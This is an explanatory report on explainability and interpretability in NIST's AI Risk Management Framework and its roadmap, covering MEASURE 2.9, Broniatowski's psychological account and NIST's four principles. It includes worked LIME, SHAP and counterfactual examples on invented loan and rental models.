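# Explainable and interpretable AI: the priority in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework Roadmap

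## What the roadmap asks for and what NIST has done about it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, sell reference materials, run time services and write technical guidance for industry. NIST is not a regulator, and its guidance on AI is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy requires the organisation to follow it.

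Congress told NIST to write guidance on the risks of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) in January 2023, with a roadmap of ten priorities. The eighth is guidance on explainability and interpretability. Roughly, explainability means describing how a system arrived at an output, and interpretability means conveying to the user what that output means. NIST does not appear to have published a document devoted to this priority since then, but the framework already covers the subject, and NIST has written a page of suggestions to go with it.

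### The framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. NIST meant it for organisations of every size and in every sector, so it is general, and each organisation decides how much risk it will bear.

The work falls under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, a bank considering a model to screen loan applications, for example, would settle who answers for the model, who needs training and what its policies require. Under Map, it would establish what the model is for, who will read its output and whom a wrong answer would hurt. The bank should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it would test the model before launch and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it would decide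 how to respond to the risks it has found, and NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them as the four options. Govern applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to begin with Map and return to it as the system and its surroundings change.

Much of the measuring concerns trustworthiness, which NIST splits into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure against attack and resilient when something goes wrong; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. Validity and reliability form the base, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. Transparency is different from explainability. A bank can disclose what data its model learned from and which applications it turned down, and still be unable to describe how the model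 got from the data to the rejections.

NIST's four short paragraphs on explainability and interpretability assume that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. That may be true, but it concerns perceived risk rather than actual risk, and a loan officer can feel at ease with a model that is going wrong. NIST gives a better reason ten pages earlier, where it lists inscrutability among the things that make AI risk hard to measure. Inscrutability can come from an opaque model, poor documentation or uncertainty inherent in the system. By that reasoning, an explanation is useful even when nobody is worried, because it helps the bank find out how the model might fail.

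### How a model can be accurate and still opaque

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule and another programmer can read it, but nobody writes the rule in a trained model. Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, called the model's parameters. The training program runs old loan applications through the model, compares each result with what happened to the loan, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. The bank can then try the model on loans it kept out of the training and count the mistakes. This is a good test of accuracy, and it doesn't require knowing what any of the parameters mean.

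Some models are still readable. If a model is a sum of ten terms, a loan officer can see that each missed payment takes, say, 12 points off the score. A neural network processes the application through many layers of arithmetic, with perhaps millions of parameters (billions in a large language model). Each parameter affects many different outputs and rarely corresponds to anything a loan officer could name, so the bank can inspect them all and still not understand the result.

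This matters because a model can be right for a bad reason. It may have learned to mark loan applicants down by neighbourhood. NIST's *Measure*, the section of its online Playbook on that function, gives ZIP codes as an example of an input that can stand in for a demographic group. The loans the bank set aside for testing come from the same neighbourhoods as the rest, so the model's error count on them may still look fine.

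NIST calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, along with secure but unfair ones, but it does not tell organisations to give them up. It warns that an organisation may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and in some cases between interpretability and privacy. Analysis can show how large the trade-off is, but NIST leaves the choice to the organisation, which should make it openly and be able to justify it.

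### The two sentences of item 8

Item 8 of the roadmap calls for guidance on explainability and interpretability, and on how to apply that guidance within the AI RMF. NIST explains that knowledge is advancing about how different audiences understand AI, and for what purposes, and that it "has identified a need" to connect the field more directly to risk management.

So NIST was asking for a way to decide what kind of explanation is sufficient for a given risk and audience, and how good it has to be. It was not calling for new explanation techniques, since researchers had already produced plenty by 2023.

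NIST commits to very little here. It says it will work with others to develop tools and benchmarks for testing and evaluation (item 2), and that it intends to investigate trade-offs between characteristics (item 4) and teams of humans and AI systems (item 7). For item 8, it has only identified a need, without giving a date or saying what form the guidance would take. NIST describes the whole list as activities that it *could* carry out with other organisations, or that those organisations could carry out themselves, and adds that its own involvement "will depend in part on resources available". It invites outsiders to write in with commitments to pursue particular items. An industry body or a university could therefore write the item 8 guidance without waiting for NIST.

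Some of the neighbouring roadmap items would partly cover explainability and interpretability anyway. Any serious guidance on trade-offs has to address the one between accuracy and interpretability, and item 7 includes the insight people draw from AI output and their oversight of the systems that produce it.

### MEASURE 2.9 and the Playbook

The framework divides each function into numbered subcategories, which NIST phrases as outcomes for an organisation to reach. MEASURE 2.9 covers explanation. An organisation that meets it has explained, validated and documented its model, and has interpreted the model's output within the context it identified under the Map function, to inform responsible use and governance.

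The reference back to Map means the bank should already have recorded the model's purposes and types of users (MAP 1.1), as well as the model's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output (MAP 2.2). Without those records, the bank has no context in which to interpret the output. However, MEASURE 1.1 lets an organisation leave a characteristic unmeasured if it will not or cannot measure it, as long as it properly documents the omission. This gives an organisation with a very opaque model a fair amount of leeway.

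NIST gives more specific guidance in the Playbook, which has eleven suggestions for MEASURE 2.9. Organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full.

Two of NIST's suggestions concern how the organisation builds the system. The first is to use, where possible, approaches that people can follow from the start, such as decision trees (chains of simple questions), nearest-neighbour methods (which compare a case with similar past cases) and generalised additive models (which work out a separate contribution for each input and add them up). The second is to verify that developers provide for explainable models, audit logs and post-hoc explanations, which a separate tool produces afterwards.

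The next group of suggestions concerns the explanations themselves. NIST suggests that the organisation use several methods, such as visualisations, rankings of the inputs by importance, and model extraction, in which a simpler model imitates the complicated one. It warns that explanations may not accurately summarise a complex system, and so suggests testing them for fidelity (whether the explanation matches what the model does), consistency, robustness and interpretability. Another suggestion has an overlapping list that adds ambiguity, interactivity and resistance to manipulation. It also divides fidelity into local and global, which roughly mean whether the explanation holds for one case and whether it holds for the model as a whole. The entry neither defines these properties nor gives a way to score them. It also uses "interpretability" inconsistently with the framework, treating it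 as a property of an explanation rather than as concerning the meaning of a system's output.

NIST also wants organisations to test explanations before deployment by asking users, and others whom the system might affect, whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. A loan applicant can report whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is accurate, since the applicant has no access to the model and a false explanation can be easier to follow than a true one. Only a test against the model itself would establish accuracy. In the neighbouring entry on transparency and accountability, NIST distinguishes four audiences for such tests (operators, end users, decision makers and the people about whom the system makes decisions) and connects the tests with recourse, a person's ability to get a wrong decision corrected.

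Under the remaining suggestions, the organisation documents the type of model, its training data and algorithms, its decision thresholds and its proposed uses. It reports error rates for different demographic groups and puts the results into a model card, a short standard description of a model. It also protects the development process against anyone who might game the explanations, and retests the model for changes as it ages.

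The entry then lists four documentation questions. Three cover the provenance of the data, what outsiders can find out about the system, and how often to check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable. The other, which is closest to the subject of item 8, is what level of explainability or interpretability the AI requires given its purpose. NIST supplies no levels, so a bank that works through the entry will know what to try and what to write down, but will still have to decide for itself when an explanation is good enough.

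The entry is also becoming outdated. Its newest reference is from 2022, and it names model types ranging from decision trees to convolutional neural networks (used mostly for images) but does not mention language models.

### The record since 2023

NIST had a team working on explainable AI before it wrote the framework. The team's web page, *AI Research* (2020), lists a workshop in January 2021 and two reports from the same year, one on four principles for explainable systems and one on the psychology of explanation. It lists no later publications. The team also planned a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems to address the field's confusing terminology, but there is no sign of it. NIST has since marked the page as no longer updated.

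None of the releases that NIST lists for the framework is the guidance that item 8 describes, which matters because a neglected web page would be weak evidence by itself. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's home page, records the opening of an online resource centre in March 2023, a profile for generative AI in July 2024 that touches on explanation among many other topics, and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

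NIST is now revising the framework, which it had promised to review formally by 2028. No draft seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the explainability paragraphs or MEASURE 2.9 will change. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the eleven suggestions will probably stay the same for some time.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The explainability paragraphs contain none of those terms, and the deletions would mainly affect other parts of the framework, such as the Govern category on workforce diversity. In the Playbook's entry for MEASURE 2.9, the closest related text is the suggestion about error rates for demographic groups. The Action Plan also proposed federal research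 on interpretability.

A revised framework may also come out under a different name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to official communications, websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents. It leaves the statutory definition of AI unchanged and uses it to define the new term, so "SI" currently means the same systems as before. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing documents. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI".

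By the day after the order, NIST had renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), although the framework's own pages still use the old term. NIST's AI centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's work in 2026 has mostly been on subjects other than explainability and interpretability. In August it issued a draft testing method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In November it announced a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a system, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST has also published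 key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

The closest of the year's documents to item 8 is a July draft in which NIST offered guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation and asked for comments by 16 September. An applicant can learn from such documentation what sort of model the bank uses and what the bank uses it for, but not why the model turned down a particular application.

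## Deciding who needs an explanation and who needs an interpretation

An applicant rejected by a bank may want to know how the model arrived at the score, and also what the score means and what to do about it. NIST assigns these questions to separate characteristics of a system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthy systems, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its output.

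NIST also says that transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability answers "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant 540 points and the cut-off is 600. Those two numbers are the "what". The sum that produced 540 is the "how". The "why" might be that the applicant has missed several payments lately and the bank considers such loans too risky. The "why" depends on the "how", because the missed payments are part of the reason only if they lowered the score.

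NIST proposes addressing poor explainability by describing how the system works, in terms that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill, and poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. The reasoning behind this approach is in David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which NIST published as internal report 8367 and cites in the framework.

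### Gist and verbatim representations

Computer scientists often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably and treat both as features of a model. Broniatowski, a systems engineer at George Washington University, argues that explaining and interpreting are distinct mental processes. He relies mainly on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to account for how people remember and use information.

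According to the theory, people store what they take in as several representations at once, including a verbatim representation of the literal detail and a gist, which is the bottom-line meaning. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a weather model gives a beachgoer a probability distribution over the hourly rainfall. The distribution is the verbatim representation, and the simplest gist is that there is essentially no chance of rain. The beachgoer forms the two in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the distribution, and the gist draws on what the beachgoer already knows and wants, such as a dry day.

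People prefer to base decisions on the least precise gist that still distinguishes their options. They first compare the options by category, typically some versus none. If all the options fall into the same category, people rank them from more to less, and they use the exact figures only if ranking also fails to distinguish the options.

Broniatowski applies this to software. A model's output is verbatim (his diagram has a prediction of 6.1342%), and describing the mechanism adds more detail of a similar kind. If people don't build gists out of verbatim detail, adding more may not help them understand what the output means. He therefore wants designers to treat explanation and interpretation as separate requirements. An explanation describes the process that produced an output, and an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's values. When a car's "check engine"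 light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected an irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

The argument is weak where it moves from psychology to design. Fuzzy-trace theory describes someone who sees the detail and forms a gist alongside it. It doesn't follow that a designer can write the gist in advance and leave out the detail, because the gist would then reflect the designer's knowledge and values, which may not be the user's.

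Numerate people can make more sense of percentages and fractions. People who readily check their intuitive answers (measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test) or enjoy mental effort (measured by the Need for Cognition scale) also tend to make more use of precise information. Within their own field, however, experts rely on gist more than novices do. Broniatowski gives the example of NASA engineers who sorted decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless".

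He concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability will suit everyone, and that designers should tailor output to each audience. Explanations would mostly go to developers, who have to debug the system, and interpretations to regulators, policymakers and general users.

### The antibiotics example

Broniatowski illustrates the difference with a system that advises physicians on antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results. For one patient, the model estimates a 5% to 10% probability of bacterial illness and recommends against a prescription.

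The explanation lists the patient's signs (such as sore throat, fever, swollen tonsils and cough), the coefficient for each, and the sum. Logistic regression converts a sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), so a probability of 5% to 10% corresponds to a sum between about −2.9 and −2.2. The explanation ends with a recommendation to give no antibiotics and do no further tests.

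In the interpretation, the physician reads that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, could cause uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance if used unnecessarily. The recommendation is the same, but none of these reasons includes a coefficient. The last two come from medical knowledge and a view about which outcomes are bad.

An expert may still prescribe, either because the patient is unusually susceptible to bacterial infection or because the physician decides that it is better to be safe than sorry. A probability of 5% to 10% means that between one in twenty and one in ten such patients has a bacterial illness, which a physician could reasonably call "some risk" even though the system's designer has called it "virtually nil". The interpretation also lists the harms of prescribing but not the harm of failing to treat a bacterial infection. Whoever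 writes it has to decide when a small risk counts as none, and that decision strongly influences what the physician will do. Broniatowski wants designers to elicit such values from users, but he leaves open how much of that work they could automate.

### The four hypothetical classifiers

In another example, Broniatowski compares four hypothetical models that detect malicious accounts on a social media platform. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, recall is the share of malicious accounts that the model flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column below, added for this report, gives the share of accounts that would have to be malicious for the row's accuracy, precision and recall all to be true.

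| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Malicious share implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.267 | 0.563 | 0.897 | 0.692 | impossible |
| Support vector machine | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 94% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 0.524 | 0.834 | 0.637 | 0.722 | impossible |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.617 | 0.718 | 19% |

A novice would rank naive Bayes last for accuracy. A computer scientist would notice that naive Bayes is right 26.7% of the time, so swapping its two labels would raise its accuracy to 73.3%. The computer scientist would also dismiss k-nearest-neighbour as little better than chance, and would suspect that the support vector machine's perfect precision is too good to be true. Broniatowski's expert picks logistic regression, which has the best precision of the remaining models, because wrongly removing an account is worse than missing a malicious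 one.

The figures are inconsistent. Let *m* be the share of accounts that are malicious. With a recall of 0.897, naive Bayes misses 0.103*m*. With a precision of 0.563, it also flags 0.696*m* innocent accounts, for a total of 0.799*m* errors. It can't flag more innocent accounts than exist, so 0.696*m* is at most 1 − *m*. That limits *m* to 0.59 and the errors to 0.47, so accuracy must be at least about 0.53, well above the reported 0.267. By the same reasoning, the k-nearest-neighbour model's accuracy must be at least 0.56. The other two rows are possible individually, but they imply very different mixes of accounts, and neither is the even split that Broniatowski assumes. He also calls the F1 scores of naive Bayes and logistic regression equal, although the table lists them as 0.692 and 0.718.

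Swapping the labels would also cause the model to miss most malicious accounts. Naive Bayes flags 89.7% of them, so the reversed model would flag only the other 10.3%.

The error in the table invalidates the ranking of the models, but not the point about accuracy, which doesn't depend on the table. On a task with two equally common classes, accuracies of 26.7% and 73.3% are equally informative, but a reader has to know about the classes to see this. The example is also a problem for the view that experts should work from the gist, because only a reader who does the arithmetic will find the error.

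### The experiments

Broniatowski's direct evidence for separating the two concepts comes from a small experiment reported in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020). Users tried prototype systems that build machine learning models automatically. Of the 86 users recruited, 43 completed at least one test and 38 also completed the full questionnaire on skills and personality. Users rated statements such as "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying" and "The system allowed me to see how it made predictions".

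The team then used factor analysis to find groups of answers that rise and fall together. They found four, which they named discovery, interpretability, explainability and visualisation. Interpretability and explainability had a correlation of 0.33, so users who rated a system highly on one were only modestly more likely to rate it highly on the other. Users who did better on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection gave higher ratings for interpretability (coefficient 0.53, standard error 0.23). No trait significantly predicted the ratings for explainability.

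This is weak evidence. The factor analysis covered 39 items with only 43 people, and the explainability factor accounted for 5% of the variance. Only four items loaded on it. One of them, about explaining the reasoning behind predictions, loaded more heavily on interpretability, and another loaded equally on visualisation. Gleaves and colleagues had also expected data science expertise and Need for Cognition to predict interpretability. Self-rated expertise had no significant effect, and neither did the group that combined Need for Cognition with extraversion and conscientiousness. The ratings were self-reported, so a user who confidently misunderstood the output would have scored well.

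*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a set of slides presented by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues by 2025, describes a plan for a better test. Medical students, residents and attending physicians will read eight emergency-room cases and decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. In six of the seven conditions, they will first learn about one of two models (a logistic regression or a decision tree) through a verbatim account, a computer scientist's gist or a clinician's gist. The seventh condition has no model. The eight cases cover every combination of yes and no from the prescribing guideline, the physician's gist and the model, so the team should be able to tell which of the three a participant follows.

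The participants will also rate their interpretation and explanation of the model. The two scales have Cronbach's alphas of 0.90 and 0.94, so people answer the items within each scale very consistently. A high alpha doesn't establish that the scales measure different things, or that people who claim to understand the model actually understand it. The team accepts that self-reports can't reveal a misinterpretation, so it will also record participants' decisions and ask how far they agree with particular gists.

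One of these measures looks doubtful. The team plans to treat agreement with the model's advice as a sign that the model is interpretable and explainable, but also expects people with a poor grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. Agreement could then indicate either understanding or the lack of it. The team also predicts that experienced clinicians will rely on gist and that the model will influence them less. The slides list a pilot as a next step, and no results seem to be public yet.

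Other medical experiments support tailoring but not a simple rule about who should get what. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice on blood products more readily when given a clinical explanation than when given only the result, or the result with SHAP values, which score each input's contribution. That fits Broniatowski's account, although clinicians can also accept wrong advice. By contrast, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists and found that these experts, working in their own field, were most accurate with detailed, step-by-step explanations.

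An experiment on diagnosing skin disease, published in August 2026, produced the most worrying result for anyone planning to give the public simple interpretations. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts became more accurate with AI help, but largely because they deferred to the system. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care clinicians resisted wrong advice and, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, did best with the prediction alone. A bank that tested its interpretations by asking applicants how convincing they were might therefore end up choosing the vaguest.

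### Two properties of a system or two needs of its readers

Broniatowski quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who distinguishes the two terms differently. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. An explainable model, in her terms, is a black box with a second model built afterwards to explain it. The logistic regression in the antibiotics example could count as interpretable under Rudin's definition, but under Broniatowski's its coefficients only explain the recommendation, and the physician still needs an interpretation.

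He also quotes Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who define interpretability as the ability to explain or present output "in understandable terms to a human". Either account of the throat infection would meet this definition if the physician could understand it.

Much current work is closer to these definitions than to NIST's. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores interpretability partly by how many parameters and layers a model has, and partly by whether explanations are consistent and match the model's behaviour. NIST would put nearly all of that under explainability, along with most of what researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Definitions of transparency vary too. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, uses the term for telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated content,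 which is much narrower than NIST's meaning. A bank that buys an "interpretable" model should ask the vendor which definition it is using.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) organises the subject by audience, with separate entries on the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects. It lists the audience's expertise among the properties of an explanation need, and puts "post hoc interpretation" and "inherently interpretable components" among the technical approaches to explainability. This separates what an audience needs from the methods for meeting that need, which NIST's pair of terms does not do.

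NIST presents explainability and interpretability as characteristics of a system, but Broniatowski's own argument makes them depend heavily on the reader. He writes that designers must ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" He applies the engineer Jens Rasmussen's ladder of abstraction to a loan system, with the loan recommendation at the top, the credit score below it, and the neural network that computes the score below that. Moving down the ladder answers "how", and moving up answers "why". The credit score is therefore how the bank reaches its recommendation and also why it runs the network. Whether a fact serves as an explanation or an interpretation depends on which question the reader asked.

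Whether an account of a system's mechanism is true depends on the system, not on who reads it, and lay readers need a true account as much as developers do. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. In Broniatowski's division of audiences, an applicant would mostly get an interpretation, but the law entitles the applicant to a true account of the mechanism, limited to the factors that mattered. A regulator who suspects that the model gives people lower scores because of their neighbourhood also needs to know how it works.

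The bank would do better to decide what to tell each reader based on the decision that reader has to make, rather than on their job title. A developer choosing how to fix the model needs to know in detail how it works. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model needs to know what the score means for this loan and when the model is unreliable. An applicant deciding whether to dispute a record or apply again later needs only a sentence or two, but the bank has to check them against the model.

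## Producing an explanation and testing it against the four principles

A bank or landlord that has decided what to tell an applicant still has to produce the explanation and find out whether it is any good. NIST's main work on this is its internal report 8312, in which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set four conditions for an explainable system:

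- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation Accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process, or both.
- **Knowledge Limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

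The Explanation principle is very easy to meet. A system that printed the same sentence on every rejection letter would satisfy it, and if the sentence were clear, the system would satisfy the Meaningful principle too. Only the Explanation Accuracy principle rules out an explanation that is clear but false. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since a model can reject the right people while its explanation gives the wrong reason.

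Phillips and colleagues treat the three principles other than Explanation as properties of the explanation, but Knowledge Limits doesn't quite fit, because it concerns when a system should answer at all. In their example, someone gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, and it returns a message that it found no bird. The message is both an answer and an explanation, but a classifier that returned nothing would also have stayed within its limits.

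### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) was stricter, requiring systems to deliver evidence or reasons "for all outputs", in the wording reproduced by ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*. NIST lists more than fifty sets of public comments on the draft, including those from Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and Cynthia Rudin.

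Google (2020) objected that the draft seemed to assume every AI system needs explaining. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it without asking for reasons. Google wanted the principles to apply in proportion to risk, and gave loan applications as a case where a more literal reading might be necessary. It also argued that a general description of a system, such as a model card, can be more useful than reasons for each output. Its hardest case was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, because a complete account of how those parameters produced one sentence would be accurate but no one could understand it.

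In the final text, Phillips and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they apply the principles to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. They also replace "all outputs" with "outputs and/or processes" and define a process broadly enough to include documentation and information about the development data. This definition is close to what the Future of Life Institute had requested in *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021).

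One change instead made the requirement stricter. The draft allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for *or* when it was sufficiently confident. The final text replaces "or" with "and", so a confident system no longer meets the requirement if it operates outside those conditions.

ITIF's *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020) raised the more basic objection that accuracy and reliability probably matter more to users' trust than explainability does. This may well be true, but it applies only to explanations meant to win trust. A rejected applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know the reason for the rejection, even if the model is usually right.

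### Choosing the form of the explanation

The explanation's purpose comes first and depends on the audience. Phillips and colleagues then describe three choices of style: the level of detail, the format and the degree of interaction. A tornado warning is a good explanation even though it omits the meteorology, because people need to act quickly. A developer looking for a fault may want a long report on the system's internal steps.

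Most methods in 2021 were declarative, meaning the system gave a fixed explanation and the reader could not ask for another. In a one-way interaction, the reader can choose the question, for example by selecting which factors to plot. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the reader questions. Phillips and colleagues knew of no such system at the time. Chatbots have since made such conversations common, although a fluent answer may still fail the Explanation Accuracy principle.

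The organisation must also choose between a model that people can read directly and a post-hoc explanation of one they can't. A readable model is its own explanation. A post-hoc tool usually needs only to submit inputs to the model and receive its outputs, so it works on almost any model, but its explanation can be wrong, as the model can.

Rudin disputes the view of some researchers that readable models are, as a general rule, less accurate, and recommends that nobody use a closed model for high-stakes decisions without proof that no readable model is equally accurate. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Rudin also calls LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation tools, ineffective and untrustworthy.

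It is hard to prove that no such model exists, since there is always another readable model to try. In practice, an organisation could build both a good readable model and the closed one, then compare their errors. If there is little difference, it has no reason to accept the extra risk of a post-hoc explanation. This is realistic when the data is a table of loan or rental applications, but much less so for a language model, as Google's example suggests.

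### A rejected rental applicant

The figures in this example are invented. A landlord's model scores applicants as follows:

score = −1 + 0.8 × years of rental history + 0.5 × income-to-rent ratio − 1.2 × missed payments

The score is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the applicant will be a reliable tenant. The formula from the antibiotics example converts it into a probability. The landlord accepts applicants with a probability of at least 0.70, which requires a score of about 0.85.

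One applicant has never rented before, earns three times the rent and has missed no payments. The applicant's score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62, so the landlord rejects the application. The average applicant scores 3.4.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of rental history | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Income-to-rent ratio | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
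| Missed payments | 0 | 0.25 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The landlord can read this model without a tool to explain it, which makes it easy to see what such tools do.

**LIME** explains one decision at a time. It makes up applicants who resemble the real one, perhaps with half a year of history or a ratio of 2.8, and runs them through the model. It fits a simple model to the results and reports that model's weights. Here the simple model can match the original, so LIME should roughly recover 0.8, 0.5 and −1.2. The largest weight is on missed payments, but this applicant has none, so missed payments can't be why the landlord said no. The weights describe how the score responds to changes in the inputs, and a reader could easily mistake them for the reasons for the decision.

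**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, which here are the inputs. Starting from the average applicant, SHAP switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one by one, records how much the output changes each time, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. This score is a simple sum, so the order makes no difference, and the results are those in the last column. They add up to −2.9, the change from the average applicant's score of 3.4 to the real applicant's 0.5.

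The order does matter for probabilities. Switching the rental history first lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.55, a drop of 0.42. Switching it after the missed payments lowers it from 0.98 to 0.62, a drop of about 0.35. SHAP would average the two orders, giving about −0.39 for rental history and +0.04 for missed payments.

The explanation also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the landlord compares this applicant with other first-time renters, who on average have no history, a ratio of 4 and no missed payments. They score 1.0, and the whole difference of −0.5 now comes from income. Both explanations are correct for their comparison groups, so a SHAP explanation should come with its baseline.

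A **counterfactual explanation** gives a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant is about 0.35 short, so 0.43 years of rental history would have been enough, as would an income ratio of about 3.7, or three months of history together with a ratio of 3.3. All three explanations are true, and there is no obvious way to decide which change is smallest, because years and income ratios have different units.

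But they are not equally useful. An applicant with no rental history can't get any without first finding another landlord. The ratio is easier to change. Someone who earns $3,000 a month and applied for a $1,000 flat could look for one at about $810.

Rounding can also make a counterfactual false. The letter should round 0.43 years up to six months, not down to five, because exactly five months gives a probability of 0.697, and the landlord would reject the applicant again.

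Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactuals can protect intellectual property because they need not reveal how a model works. They also warn that several explanations together may reveal more than a single one does. Here, someone who has the exact changes in history and income can work out that a year of history counts 1.6 times as much as one point on the ratio.

### Testing whether people understand

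All of these explanations meet the Explanation principle. Researchers often use simulation to test whether an explanation is Meaningful. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict what the output would be if the input changed.

Suppose a tester tells people only that six months of history would have been enough for this applicant. The tester then asks about someone with a full year of history, the same income and one missed payment. Most people would probably expect the landlord to accept, but the score is 0.1, a probability of 0.52, and the landlord says no. The counterfactual was clear and true, but it didn't teach them how the model works. That would matter a great deal to an employee who handles appeals for the landlord, though perhaps not to an applicant who only wants to know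 what to do next.

More detail about a model does not reliably help people predict its output. In an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted regression models' estimates of house prices and also made their own estimates. According to Phillips and colleagues, people could sometimes predict a less transparent model more accurately than a more transparent one, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them.

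Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people do a task. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, for example, compared how well people spotted fake hotel reviews with and without a machine's explanations. Task performance is closer to what most organisations care about, but if the model is usually right, people who copy it will do well whether or not they understand the explanation. A good test therefore needs to include cases where the model is wrong.

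These experiments date from 2021 or earlier. The 2025 and 2026 medical experiments in the previous section had mixed results, so it would be unwise to assume that an explanation improves decisions without testing it with its intended users.

### Testing whether the explanation is true

The most direct way to test the Explanation Accuracy of a post-hoc tool that builds a simpler model is to count how often the simpler model and the original give the same output. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because two models can give the same output in every case for different reasons. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that explanations which reproduce a closed model's predictions can still mislead users.

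Deletion tests go further by removing the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important. If certain pixels are the reason a classifier labels a picture "cat", deleting them should make that label less likely. Wojciech Samek and colleagues deleted the most important pixels gradually and measured how the classification score changed. But the score may change simply because the altered picture looks unlike anything in the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on pictures with the pixels removed before measuring its accuracy.

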